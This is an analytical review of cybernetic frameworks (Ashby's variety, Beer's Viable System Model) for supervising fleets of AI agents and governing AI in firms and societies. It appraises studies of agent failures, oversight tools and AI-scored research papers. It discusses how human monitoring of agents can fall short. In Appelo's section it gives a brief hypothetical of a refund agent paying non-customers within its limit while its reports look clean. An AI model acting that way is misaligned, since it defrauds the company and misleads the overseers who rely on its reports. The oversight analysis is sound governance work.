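A company can fail the gain condition, unlike the entropy condition, but V has no fixed meaning. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close by can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Ashby concludes that variety may depend on the observer's powers of discrimination. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) also mentions several ways to quantify variety, including entropy.

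Suppose five agents can each take 20 classes of action, and a supervisor can handle 50 different situations. The table gives four defensible counts of the agents' variety and the gain each requires, first for five agents and then for six.

| What counts as one state | Five agents | Gain | Six agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action by one agent | 100 | 2 | 120 | 2.4 |
| The mix of actions, whoever takes them | 42,504 | 850 | 177,100 | 3,542 |
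| Every agent's action at once | 3,200,000 | 64,000 | 64,000,000 | 1,280,000 |
| The same, weighted by frequency | about 22 | below 1 | about 41 | below 1 |

The first row adds (5 × 20), the third multiplies (20⁵), and the second resembles the distant view of the semaphore. In the last row, each agent takes one routine action 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 19 classes of action. Each agent's entropy is 0.89 bits, so five independent agents have about 4.5 bits, the same as 22 equally likely combinations. By that count the supervisor needs no gain, but entropy gives little weight to rare actions, which could include deleting every patient record.

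The units of variety are also ambiguous, because Ashby used the term for both a number of states and its logarithm in bits. Measured in bits, the joint combinations have a variety of 21.6 and the supervisor 5.6, so the CASE formula would give a required gain of 3.8.

The word "combinatorially" implies the count in the third row, which is right when the proper response to one agent depends on what all the others are doing. If the agents work on unrelated things, the first row is enough. Real groups lie in between. Suppose two of the five agents share a database and the other three work separately. The supervisor then faces 20 × 20 = 400 combinations from the pair and 60 single actions from the rest, 460 in all, and needs a gain of 9.2. CASE's emergence layer already calls for companies to keep a map of which agents share data or send each other messages. That map could also show which actions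 to multiply and which to add.

Human variety isn't fixed either, since a company can hire. Two supervisors who each handle 50 situations can together produce 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of responses, which cuts the third row's gain for five agents from 64,000 to 1,280. Five supervisors with one agent each need no gain, because each supervisor's 50 exceeds the agent's 20. They would still have to coordinate whenever their agents affected one another, and paying five salaries to supervise five agents may defeat the purpose of using agents. The objection to unaided oversight is then its cost, which is for managers to weigh.

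### Measuring supervision directly

An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* suggests a better unit, bits per second. A ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that this is enough to control the ship, so Ashby asks the reader to use it to estimate an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten the ship. The estimate starts from control that is known to work instead of a list of every possible disturbance.

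A company could similarly count decisions per hour. Suppose its agents take 3,000 actions in the busiest hour, a review of the records finds 60 that a person should have decided, and the supervisor can carefully decide 20 an hour. If V counts actions per hour, the required gain is 3,000/20 = 150. A filter that passes on one action in 150 meets the condition exactly, but at least 40 of the 60 never reach the supervisor. A better filter would not solve this, because all 60 need a person. The company has to add two more supervisors, run fewer agents, or let some of the decisions wait, which is safe only if the agents wait too or the company can reverse what they did.

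The gain condition also does not measure whether the supervisor decides correctly, but the company could test this with planted faults. In the busiest hour, it could submit 20 requests it knows to be harmful, in a form that cannot do damage, and count how many reach the supervisor and how many the supervisor refuses. If 15 arrive and the supervisor refuses 12, supervision has caught 60 per cent of the 20. Repeating the test after the fleet has doubled would show whether supervision had kept up, without an estimate of V. CASE already has companies inject faults to check that its safeguards respond, so this test would add little work.

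Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, interpret their output and intervene. Telukunta and colleagues present the gain condition as a testable version of this duty and suggest that auditors ask each company for its variety calculation. If regulators follow this advice, the choice of measure will have legal consequences. Two companies with the same five agents and the same supervisor could submit gains of 2 and 64,000, both correctly calculated, so an auditor would learn more from the share of planted faults caught. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

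### Studies of failures, tools and companies

The paper supports the framework with three studies of public material. The first screened 363 candidate failures and kept 62: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each involved a system that planned and used tools by itself, and was documented in enough detail to show how the system went wrong. The study excluded robots, self-driving cars and failures that occurred only in benchmarks. Of the 62 failures, 48 date from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026.

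To code each failure, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 read the source under two differently worded sets of instructions and extracted features of the failure, which fixed rules then used to assign layers to the failure. The primary layer is the earliest one that could have stopped the failure if it had worked properly, and the other layers that contributed are secondary. GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another provider, repeated the coding. The first author settled the disagreements, and those between the two models raised the sample from 50 to 62.

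| Layer | Primary | Primary or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 | 53 |
| Group of agents (emergence) | 7 | 17 |
| Human supervision | 2 | 43 |
| Operations | 1 | 49 |

The authors acknowledge that they found far fewer primary codes in the emergence and supervision layers than they had expected. They attribute this to the earliest-layer rule, which assigns a failure to the single agent whenever a well-built agent would have avoided it. Their headline finding is that 51 of the 62 failures, or 82 per cent, crossed layers, meaning that each had at least one secondary code.

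Those secondary codes are much less reliable than the primary ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between Claude's two readings and 0.64 between the two models, but it covers only the primary codes and the decision to include an incident. Agreement on the secondary codes was measured by the Jaccard overlap, the number of layers on both models' lists divided by the number on either. If one model lists supervision and operations and the other lists only operations, the overlap is 0.5. The average was 0.173, so two capable models with the same instructions disagreed about most of the contributing layers. The 82 per cent depends on those layers, and its 95 per cent interval of 71 to 90 allows for sample size but not for disagreement between coders.

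Even with more reliable codes, the study could not show that weak supervision contributes to failures, because it doesn't measure how common weak supervision is where nothing has gone wrong. The third study finds little published evidence of strong supervision anywhere, so a coder could probably connect poor supervision with almost any incident.

The second study rated 22 tools from their public documentation. Six filter what agents may do, nine record and assess what they did, and seven run agents and can pause them for a person's approval. The study rated coverage of a layer as "full" if the documentation describes at least one of the layer's mechanisms in working detail, and "partial" if it claims one with little detail. No tool had full coverage of the emergence layer, and three had partial coverage. The lack of full coverage is striking because describing one mechanism in working detail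 would have been enough. The study accepts that this result may only reflect a lack of buyers, since few companies yet run large groups of agents.

The same low standard makes the positive ratings less impressive. Eight tools are rated as fully covering the supervision layer, which has nine mechanisms, but a well-documented approval step could be enough to earn that rating. LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK are among the eight, although each has a cross for both audit and policy in Enderle's table. The two tables measure different things, and the raters in each case had their own framework to promote.

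For the third study, the authors scored 35 companies' deployments from case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. Each layer received a score between 0 and 1, with 0.25 for having about a quarter of its mechanisms in partial use. They counted anything a company had not disclosed as absent. The overall index is

M = 0.6 × (lowest layer score) + 0.4 × (average layer score),

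and the lowest of the five maturity levels runs up to 0.25. All 35 deployments fell into it, with scores from 0 to 0.125.

The most common profile, shared by 28 companies, was 0.25 in every layer except emergence, which scored 0. This gives an average of 0.1875 and an index of 0.075. These 28 would have fallen below the threshold even under a plain average, without the index's heavy weight on the lowest score. But every company scored 0 for emergence, and with one layer at zero, the other three have to average 0.83 to reach the next level. The result is therefore uniform largely because no company had published anything about monitoring how its agents interact. The paper considers a gap in disclosure an unlikely explanation, because the tools for such monitoring hardly exist. That may be true of products on sale, but a company could have built its own tools and seen no reason to describe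 them in a blog.

Only the first of the three studies had a second coding, and none of them tests the supervision layer. The first records judgements that supervision was among the causes of a failure, while the others record what vendors and companies say they have. The authors did not calculate human variety, agent variety or gain for any team, or compare teams that use tiers, packets and alerts with teams that do not. They offer the studies as validation of the framework's structure, not as precise measurement, and leave a controlled simulation to future work.

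### The authors' own platforms

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron also draw on production platforms that, by their account, serve large companies in more than a hundred markets. A new agent there has to pass automatic checks of its monitoring, its declared links to other agents and its access to tools. Its later actions go through a gateway that can refuse or reverse them. They report that the most serious near-incidents always combined a gap in one agent's monitoring with the spread of its error to others. They also found that stop switches and rollbacks stayed useful only where staff practised them, and that supervision became the limit on growth once automated deployment had removed the queue for new agents.

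This is self-reported, without company names or figures, and the authors claim only that it demonstrates feasibility. The observation about growth comes closest to being evidence for the gain condition. It fits the condition, but it would fit equally well if every agent added the same fixed amount of work, because removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. To show that the burden grows combinatorially, they would have to publish agent counts and supervision hours at several dates, and the hours would have to rise much faster than the number of agents.

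## Giving an organization's functions to AI

The CASE framework starts from a company that already has thousands of agents. Someone must first decide which parts of an organization to hand to AI. Several writers use Beer's functions to make this decision for organizations of people, including large companies, a two-person consultancy and universities. ViableOS instead generates a whole team of agents from the start.

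### A description that agents can query

A large company's knowledge of itself is usually scattered, with the strategy in slides, the processes in manuals and much of the rest in people's heads. In *Corporate Consilience*, Kontra (2026) blames this for the failure of large projects. He cites Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects, in which 8.5 per cent finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg attributes the failures to optimism, deliberate misstatement and commitments that become hard to abandon. Kontra argues that a failure rate this stable over fifty years must have a structural cause, which doesn't follow, because people may have been just as optimistic throughout. His point about agents doesn't depend on that argument. An agent that can read only one department's files will work from that department's picture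 of the company.

He therefore proposes the **Spec-Driven Organization**, which keeps one description of itself for both people and agents. The description consists of linked text files, or specs. Each file has a type, such as strategy, process, system, data, decision, policy or agent prompt, and records its owner, the worldview it was written from and the evidence for it. Git, the version-control program, keeps every earlier version.

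Kontra mentions a warehouse where a "48-hour" process takes 72 hours when an old computer system crashes on Thursdays. An entry for that process could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Process |
| Owner | Warehouse manager |
| Worldview | The warehouse's: an order is finished when it leaves the building |
| Evidence | Dispatch records for the last three months |
| Links | Runs on the old stock system; supports the delivery promise to customers |
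| Text | Staff dispatch each order within 48 hours. When the stock system crashes, usually on a Thursday, allow 72. |

Suppose a customer orders on Wednesday evening and asks when the goods will ship. An agent looks up the process, reads the exception and answers that they should ship on Friday but may not ship until Saturday. When someone asks what would happen if the company retired the stock system, another agent follows the links back to every process that runs on it, and then to the promises that depend on those processes. Kontra regards such what-if analysis, which companies used to commission as one-off studies, as System 4 work.

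He also wants the company to configure its software and produce its documents from the same entries. This removes contradictions between departments, but those contradictions can alert people to errors. If the entry is wrongly set to 24 hours, the website, the customer agent and the delivery schedule will all use that figure, and nobody will notice a mismatch.

The owner field shows who is responsible for an entry, but Kontra doesn't set out a step-by-step procedure for approving changes. Git records who changed a file, and a company can set up its Git server to block a change until the owner approves it. Kontra also wants local staff to be able to amend the description, since they may know things that head office doesn't, such as what happens at the warehouse on Thursdays.

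When two departments disagree, he wants the description to keep both claims and record each one's holder and degree of confidence. He takes this from the ontologist Kurt Cagle, who joins the two views at a "portal" that records how their terms correspond. Sales may say 72 hours and the warehouse 48, and both may be right if sales starts counting at payment. Keeping both claims is sensible, but the agent still has to give the customer one date, so somebody has to decide which claim the agent should use.

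Some disputes involve several kinds of governance, such as data, security and compliance. An agent that reads a single customer record can fall under six kinds. For these cases, Kontra proposes an **Orchestration Governance Center**, which he compares to a constitutional court. It may overrule the head of security where security and compliance conflict, but it doesn't write the security rules. It records its decisions in the description, where the people it governs can read them, and it needs the backing of the chief executive or the board.

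Kontra identifies this centre with Systems 4 and 5 together, on the grounds that whoever decides what the organization is should also reason about its environment. Combining them weakens the comparison with a court, because System 5 is supposed to settle conflicts between Systems 3 and 4, and a centre that also does System 4's work is a party to those conflicts. In the dental company, the people who want to rebuild the app for veterinary surgeons would also decide whether the rebuild should come before fixing the backlog of bugs. The centre could separate the two jobs, but Kontra doesn't provide for that.

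He does provide for inspection: he creates posts for "reality-grounding auditors" and lets front-line observation overrule the description. These auditors would have to visit the warehouse. Elsewhere he has audits query the description, but an audit that did only that would find nothing wrong with a 48-hour process.

As a cheap first step, Kontra suggests building an **archetypal synthetic company**, a model of a typical firm in the same business made only from public knowledge. The synthetic company contains no secrets, so a real company can analyse it with any outside AI model and apply the results to itself by analogy. It deliberately leaves out the organization chart and the particular computer systems, so it would miss problems such as a stock system that crashes on Thursdays. Kontra treats every gap between the typical firm and the real one as a finding to investigate, but somebody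 has to know the real firm well enough to see the gap.

Kontra's proposal has not been tried. He bases it on patterns he has seen in practice, offers five propositions for others to test, and states that he has no quantitative evidence of better outcomes. He considers it less suitable for small teams that work in one place.

### Two people and their AI tools

In *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, Belshaw maps the business he runs with one partner in north-east England. The business advises organizations with a social purpose on technology and the future of work. His diagram shows four operating units: a training programme called TechFreedom, client work, public writing, and tools for practitioners. A column for coordination links them to "Inside/Now", "Outside/Future" and "Identity/Policy", his labels for Systems 3, 4 and 5.

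An alarm line runs from the work straight to Identity/Policy. In practice, either partner can stop a piece of work over a credible concern about ethics, safety, privacy or capacity, and both must agree before it restarts. Belshaw first thought that such a small firm hardly needed an alarm, but he changed his mind because his firm lacks the layers of managers who may notice trouble in a large company.

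The two partners would alternate in the System 3 role each quarter. Whoever holds it would track commitments and cash, and allocate days within a budget both have agreed. The budget has to protect time for unpaid work on writing and tools, because clients are always waiting for the paid work. For System 3\*, the partners would read participants' raw feedback before either writes it up, and check the payment and accounting records each month instead of trusting a figure one of them quotes.

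Belshaw allows AI to help with every function, within limits:

| Function | Uses he accepts | Uses he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Drafting, building, analysis | Plausible work that nobody can properly inspect |
| System 2 | Routing, handovers, consistency checks | Building a wrong assumption into every workflow |
| Systems 3 and 3\* | Modelling capacity and finances; comparing reports with raw evidence | Treating dashboards and agents' summaries as reality |
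| System 4 | Collecting and comparing signals; suggesting hypotheses | Mistaking generated possibilities for evidence or strategy |
| System 5 | Asking awkward questions; stress-testing a decision | Delegating policy, moral judgement, legitimacy or accountability |

He adds that the audit must not share a model or a layer of instructions with the work it audits, a rule that a designer could check. If one model drafts a course and then summarizes the complaints about it, it may overlook the same fault twice. ViableOS satisfies the first half of this rule by running its auditor on another provider's model. But it writes the instructions for the auditor and the agents it audits from one configuration file, so a mistake in that file could affect both.

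Belshaw published the diagram while his partner was on holiday, and his partner had not agreed to it. It shows how Belshaw would like to run their firm, and there are no results yet.

FIELD STATION is also developing RACK, a tool for writing down how a person or team works and turning that into instructions for AI tools. Belshaw, in *Introducing RACK*, presents it as System 2 and distinguishes three kinds of instruction. A charity might use them like this:

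| Kind | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Required | "Leave out clients' names, because they have not consented" | Nobody further down; it must carry a written reason |
| Default | "Write letters in plain English" | Whoever is nearest the work, without permission |
| Personal | "Give me the conclusion first" | Its owner; it never leaves that person's machine |

RACK notifies a user immediately when a shared rule overrides a personal one. It doesn't record or report who has changed a default. Belshaw has watched clients ask whether a tool could flag people who depart from the guidelines, then make the flag compulsory, and end up with a report on who had disobeyed. He leaves such reports out of RACK so that coordination can't turn into surveillance in this way.

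If all twenty caseworkers at the charity drop the same default, the default is probably bad, and with this omission, RACK gives nobody a way to find out. The staff would have to raise the problem themselves, as with any other office rule. "Required" binds the user, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model will comply, and neither do ViableOS's written rules. A charity that must keep names out of letters therefore needs software that removes them. RACK is also designed to share instructions, while the audit rule forbids sharing them between an auditor and the work being audited. Belshaw wants to build this separation into RACK early because adding it later would be harder.

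### Five functions without the audit and the alarm

The management writer Jurgen Appelo wants a version of Beer's model that people can learn without a course. In *The Ultimate Framework Makes a Comeback*, he renames the five functions and draws them like a dartboard, with identity in the centre to show that it doesn't give orders from above. The unit he diagnoses can be a person, a team, a multinational or a single AI agent.

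| Appelo's name | Nearest function | His example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | System 1 | A support agent issues a refund |
| Harmony | System 2 | Agents share a protocol so that they don't duplicate work |
| Economy | System 3 | A budget, rate limit or guardrail |
| Strategy | System 4 | Agents scan social media for market trends |
| Identity | System 5 | A system prompt or constitution that encodes values |

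For now, he leaves out the algedonic channel, System 3\* and diagrams of recursion. The first two omissions matter most for agents. Suppose the support agent may refund up to £50 and starts making £40 payments to people who were never customers. Each payment is within the limit, and the agent's report shows hundreds of quickly settled complaints. Someone who checked the payments would see the fraud in minutes, but the simplified version has no function for checking them. It also has no channel through which a suspicious bookkeeper could alert the top.

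Appelo reserves none of the five functions for people. He asks clients how people, teams and agents share the functions, and what evidence shows that the arrangement works. His own examples still rely on people more than the table suggests. Someone has to write the system prompt that encodes an agent's values, and that prompt can give many agents an organization's values without an AI having decided what they are. Appelo describes revising his newsletter's title and tagline with Claude and ChatGPT as pure identity work, but he chose among the models' suggestions himself.

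### Scoring research papers

The remaining two proposals include data. Both come from Salford Business School, as does *Pathways to AGI*. British universities submit their research to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades each paper from unclassified to 4\*. Only papers at 3\* and 4\* earn government funding, so universities first review their own papers to choose the best. Universities spent an estimated £430 million on preparation, and review groups were the largest item, at 34 per cent, or about £146 million.

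*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (Fletcher, Vu Khan and Fletcher, 2025) tested whether a language model could do some of this reviewing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 822 business and management papers that 11 institutions had submitted to the 2021 assessment. It scored each paper five times, out of 100, for rigour, originality and significance, at a temperature of 0.2 (a setting that allows slight variation between answers), and the researchers used the mean.

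They could not compare these scores with the real grades, because the assessors had destroyed the grades of individual papers. Only each institution's percentages survive. The researchers therefore worked backwards. If a university submitted 40 papers and 10 of them received 4\*, they put the 4\* boundary between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Combining the institutions gave these figures:

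| Boundary | Combined score | Range across institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1\* and 2\* | 49.35 | 45.75 to 53.50 |
| 2\* and 3\* | 58.52 | 55.75 to 63.00 |
| 3\* and 4\* | 69.06 | 63.25 to 76.58 |

This procedure makes the model agree with each institution's percentages whatever scores it gives, because even random scores can be ranked and divided to match them. If the model judged papers as the assessors did, the boundaries should fall in the same place at every institution. But the 4\* boundaries range over more than 13 points, while the whole 3\* band is only 10.5 points wide. A paper with a score of 70 would get 4\* at the most lenient boundary and 3\* at the strictest.

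Eighteen papers provided a second check because two institutions had each submitted them. The model gave 15 of the 18 the same grade both times. Two of the other three crossed the line between 2\* and 3\*, which decides funding. Fletcher and colleagues infer about 90 per cent confidence in selecting papers by AI alone, but the check measures only how consistently the model grades, so a reviewer who always made the same mistake would pass it. The largest gap between two scores for one paper was 12.4 points, more than the width of the 3\* band, even though each score was a mean of five.

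The data better support the modest use the researchers also propose. In that use, people would spend their time on papers near a boundary or with widely varying scores, and the model would help confirm the rest.

The study treats internal review as resource control, a System 3 function, and describes the AI as a "functional substitution" there that leaves human judgement in Systems 2 and 5. The numerical results don't depend on Beer's model, because the prompts specify a "hypercritical" reviewer and the REF criteria without mentioning the model. The study uses Beer's functions only to interpret the results, and another reader could classify the task differently. For example, reading the papers instead of accepting each department's account of its best work resembles System 3\*.

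The interpretation also goes beyond the experiment. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that AI can take over System 3 work without degrading the system's integrity. But they scored papers from a finished assessment, and no university changed how it worked, so the experiment could not have detected such damage.

### Finding reusable knowledge

In the second Salford study, *Serendipity with Generative AI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) use Beer's model more heavily. They observe that operating units solve problems and then file the solutions where nobody else finds them. They suggest that AI can ease transduction, which here means translating such knowledge for another function.

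The researchers gave GPT-4o 206 papers that one university department had published between 2021 and 2025. They defined 18 kinds of reusable "component", from templates and checklists to theories and paradigms, and prompted GPT-4o to name and describe any it found. The reported total was 711, or about 3.5 per paper. The most common were models (171), patterns (129) and frameworks (118). However, the counts in the published table add up to 713, including seven entries recording that GPT-4o had found nothing.

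The study then assigns a role to each function:

| Function | Role in reusing knowledge |
|---|---|
| System 1 | Produces the documents that contain the components |
| System 2 | Spots duplicated work and coordinates reuse |
| System 3 | Provides the AI system and controls how components spread |
| System 4 | Searches the components for answers to outside change |
| System 5 | Encourages a culture of reuse |

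Here too, removing Beer's model would leave the 711 components unchanged, because the extraction prompt doesn't refer to it. It would remove the advice on who should do what, but that advice isn't settled. The discussion section puts the repository of components in System 3, while the conclusion gives its stewardship to System 4. A company could reasonably store the repository in one system and use it in the other, but the paper doesn't make clear which should run it.

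The larger uncertainty is how many of the components anyone could reuse. GPT-4o extracted a "pattern" from a paper on audit committees, which was that committees with women on them tend to pay auditors less for services other than auditing. The prompt defined a pattern as a proven solution to a recurring problem, but this one is a statistical association, and a company that appointed women to its audit committee because of it might not see those fees fall. The study reports no error rate for the extraction.

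It reports no reuse either. In an illustration, a manufacturer uses four components to survive a supplier's collapse in five days, but the figures for the improvement are left blank. Fletcher and Vu Khan propose that recombining old knowledge works better in a crisis than inventing something new, and they nevertheless treat this as confirmed because the model extracts components quickly. To test it, they would have to give the repository to some teams and not others, then compare how well the two groups solved the same problem.

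### Which functions people should keep

There is least disagreement about using AI in System 4. Fletcher and Vu Khan want AI there because nobody has time to read everything an organization writes, and because a model can search across departments that rarely talk to one another. Kontra expects agents to run what-if analyses for a similar reason. Belshaw agrees that AI makes it practical to watch the outside world, and objects only to treating the AI's ideas as findings.

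They differ more over System 3. Fletcher and colleagues would automate part of it because it is overloaded and because personal connections and lack of time make people's judgments erratic, whereas a model is at least "consistently imperfect". That consistency makes a bias easier to measure, but a single model that undervalues an unusual method will mark down every paper that uses it. With ten reviewers, different prejudices would partly cancel out. Belshaw worries about power, because he thinks organizations tend to give new AI capacity to management, which turns System 3 from coordinating units to watching them. He would rather give the capacity to the people doing the work.

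The scoring tool strengthens System 3 if managers see the scores. It helps System 1 if authors see them first and can revise their papers, and Fletcher and colleagues suggest such a service for researchers who are nervous about showing unfinished work.

None of these authors proposes handing System 5 to AI. Appelo includes an agent's system prompt in System 5 but doesn't discuss whether people should decide what the prompt contains. Kontra and Belshaw both keep the function for people. Kontra argues that somebody outside a description has to certify that it matches the world, because this can't be established from the description alone. Belshaw holds that a use of AI is acceptable only if people can still understand the result and answer for it. Even if a model chose between the bug backlog and the veterinary app as well as the founder does, the founder would still have to explain the choice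 to the dentists.

However, keeping the decision may not be enough for the founder to control it. If the same model estimates the cost of the backlog for System 3 and forecasts the veterinary market for System 4, a tendency to overrate new products will skew both figures towards the rebuild, and the founder will see the two functions agree. Belshaw's rule about separate models covers only the audit, but the founder needs the same independence between Systems 3 and 4, because System 5 can't notice a conflict if both make the same error.

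## Diagnosing the effects of AI on institutions and society

Suppose every hospital in a country buys the same program to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the program underrates old people's symptoms. Each hospital may have too few such patients to notice the fault, and only someone with data from all of them could find it. Perez Rios, a specialist in organizational cybernetics at the University of Valladolid, uses Beer's model to look for missing functions of this kind in institutions and whole societies. His August 2025 article, *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*, appears to be the fullest peer-reviewed application of the model to AI governance.

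He asks whether people have the methods to benefit from AI while dealing with its harms. He claims that the VSM, with his own framework for applying it, helps to analyse AI's effects at every scale from the individual to the planet. He also claims that his list of organizational faults gives decision-makers a shared language, much as disease names let doctors quickly tell each other what is wrong with a patient. He says that the article contains no new data and does not review remedies in detail.

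He designed neither tool for AI. The list dates from 2008, and he presented the framework in *Models of organizational cybernetics for diagnosis and design* (2010) as a guide for managers in public and private organizations.

### Four stages and a matrix

The framework starts with the organization's identity, purpose and boundaries. Perez Rios thinks it makes no sense to diagnose a system before settling these, and he considers this step crucial for AI platforms. Observers can disagree about them. For example, a chatbot's maker may see it as a study aid while parents see it as a way to keep children online, so they would look for different faults.

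The second stage divides the problem into levels. No ministry can deal with all the effects of AI in every town, so the analyst splits the environment into smaller ones and assigns an organization to each, for example one for the country, one for each region and one for each town. The analyst could also divide the environment by industry, which would give different levels.

In the third stage, the analyst takes one level at a time and checks whether Systems 1 to 5, System 3\* and the channels between them each exist, have what they need and do their jobs. An audit office without inspectors meets only the first condition, and one whose inspectors do no inspections meets only the first two. ViableOS's checker tests little more than the first condition.

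The fourth stage checks whether the levels agree, especially on the goals their System 5s set. If national policy is to protect patients' records but a region pays hospitals to share them with developers, this stage should reveal the conflict.

The **Recursion Levels–Key Factors Matrix** puts the whole structure in one table. Each row is a recursion level, and each column is something the analyst needs to know about it, such as its purpose, environment, stakeholders, legal requirements or actions. The analyst can read down the purpose column to check whether the levels' purposes contradict one another. Perez Rios gives a generic matrix with ten columns but doesn't fill one in for AI.

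### Twenty-six pathologies

The **Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies** sorts 26 common faults into three groups.

| Group | Number | What goes wrong | One of his AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 4 | Levels are missing or their responsibilities overlap | National and local bodies deal with AI, but no regional ones do |
| Functional | 17 | One of Beer's functions is missing, weak or overactive | Nobody independently audits AI's impact on vulnerable groups |
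| Information and communication | 5 | Information doesn't reach the people who need it | Agencies track AI's effects in incompatible databases |

A "headless chicken" is an organization whose System 4 is missing or doesn't work. Perez Rios's example is a country that is slow to adopt AI literacy programmes or to anticipate new risks. These failings differ, because a country may be slow to adopt a programme after its experts looked ahead and advised waiting for better evidence, in which case its System 4 worked. An analyst would have to find out what the experts advised and whether decision-makers followed the advice.

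An **autopoietic "beast"** is a part of an organization that pursues its own growth at the expense of the whole. ("Autopoietic" is a biological term for something that produces itself.) An example is an AI ethics board that cares more about its own expansion than about whether anybody follows ethical policies. Growth alone doesn't prove that a board has this problem, because a board whose staff doubles while the number of systems it has to review triples may well be too small.

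**Insufficient algedonic channels** leave an organization without alarms for critical problems. Perez Rios applies this to a society that lacks monitoring or public feedback channels for detecting effects such as algorithmic bias. In the hospital example, monitoring is needed as well as feedback because an old man who waits six hours doesn't know that a program underrated his symptoms, so he has no reason to report it.

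Perez Rios gives AI examples for 21 of the 26 pathologies. One of the five he omits is the dominance of System 1, in which the operating units are too powerful for the rest of the organization to restrain. That seems the most obvious diagnosis for a country whose AI companies have outgrown its regulators, though he mentions the concentration of power in corporations elsewhere in the article. His numbering also changes between sections. Functional pathology 9 is a weak connection between Systems 3 and 1 in the original list but a missing System 3\* among the AI examples. Since the vocabulary is intended for quick communication, it is better to refer to the pathologies by name than by number.

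### From the individual to the planet

Perez Rios sorts the possible harms of AI into seven levels: the individual, the local community, the region, the country, Europe, the world and the planet. Individuals who rely on AI for decisions may lose the habit of critical thinking and some sense of their own values and goals. AI-driven psychological techniques may also manipulate people's beliefs. In local communities, people may meet less often, and those without the technology or the skills to use it may fall behind. A council that lets AI make local decisions may bypass the democratic process.

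At the national level, he expects governments to be tempted to put economic growth ahead of social and ethical concerns. He lists the risks of mass surveillance, biased decisions in courts and employment, and deepfakes that undermine trust in elections. Accountability may also suffer when a policy fails and nobody can tell whether an official or a machine made the final decision. Globally, he warns of a race for dominance, AI-driven weapons and the exploitation of poorer countries, with no global institution strong enough to set common rules.

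He says that nearly all of these effects "may" happen, and he doesn't estimate how likely or how large they are. For every effect he names at the world and planetary levels, he cites the same 2024 publication by Rainie, Anderson and others, sometimes with a second source. The list is therefore a reasonable inventory of concerns, but readers can't tell from it which deserves attention first.

Perez Rios mentions each effect only once, although he notes that some occur at several levels. This makes it harder to decide who should act. He lists deepfakes at the country level, but someone abroad may make one, a global platform may spread it, and the victim may be a candidate for mayor. Deciding what each level should do belongs to the third and fourth stages, which he doesn't apply to any actual country or agency. His examples of pathologies are also hypothetical.

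### A national AI regulator

The following illustrative row describes an invented regulator and does not come from the article. It combines the general information from the second stage with the functions examined in the third, and is shown vertically to save space.

| Factor | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Developers, organizations that use AI, the people affected, courts, foreign regulators |
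| Purpose | Keep harm from AI within the limits set by parliament while allowing useful systems |
| Operations (System 1) | Separate offices for health, employment and finance, which license systems and investigate complaints |
| Coordination (System 2) | One definition of a serious incident; one shared file for each product |
| Control (System 3) | Divides inspectors and the testing budget among the offices |
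| Audit (System 3\*) | Unannounced checks of the offices' work, including fresh tests of licensed systems |
| Intelligence (System 4) | Follows research, supervised trials and incidents abroad |
| Policy (System 5) | A board that settles conflicts within the regulator's legal mandate |
| Algedonic channel | A direct line to the board for evidence of deaths or widespread harm |

The audit entry depends on the boundary drawn in the first stage. Inspecting companies is the regulator's ordinary work, so it belongs to System 1 here. System 3\* checks whether the health office inspected the triage program properly. A regulator could inspect thousands of companies and still have nobody checking its own decisions. If the system under study were the country's whole AI sector, the companies would be System 1 and the regulator's inspections could be System 3\*. Perez Rios's example of missing audits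 fits that wider boundary.

The split into offices follows from Beer's argument, which Fletcher and Khan repeat, that no centre can process enough variety to direct every action in detail. The health office needs freedom to judge medical products. But if a triage program and a recruitment tool use the same language model, two offices may test it separately and reach opposite conclusions, unless the shared file shows that both products use it.

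Regulators already have some of what System 4 needs. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes how governments are building safety institutes, model evaluation centres, and sandboxes in which companies try out products under supervision. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) identifies technical sandboxes as the foundation of regulatory learning under the EU's AI Act. Such learning matters because the behaviour of generative AI emerges from how its components interact and is not all explicitly programmed. However, regulators learn from a sandbox mainly about the products that companies bring to it, and a developer with something to hide may stay away. Regulators therefore also need incident reports and their own research.

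Suppose System 4 staff then report that developers often change their products after receiving a licence. They want inspectors to test licensed products again, while System 3 staff want inspectors to clear the backlog of new applications. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) supports retesting in the case of AI agents. It argues from Ashby's law that a single audit can't be the only oversight of agents that keep producing new behaviour, and describes this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof. The board has to decide how many inspectors to assign to each job. Filling in the row shows that this decision belongs to the board, but doesn't determine the right split.

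### Choosing a policy

The taxonomy also leaves such choices open because it contains opposite faults. System 3 can intervene too much in the operating units, or its connection with them can be too weak. Given the same facts, a developer who has to apply for a new licence after every update may sincerely diagnose the first fault, while a patients' group may sincerely diagnose the second. Perez Rios gives no measure of the right amount of intervention.

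If the regulator's diagnosis finds that hospitals never report errors by the triage program, the regulator can identify the missing channel, but it needs legal authority to make them report. The AI Act confers legal powers of this kind. As Perez Rios summarizes it, the Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The matrix can include a column for legal requirements, but legislators have to decide what those requirements are.

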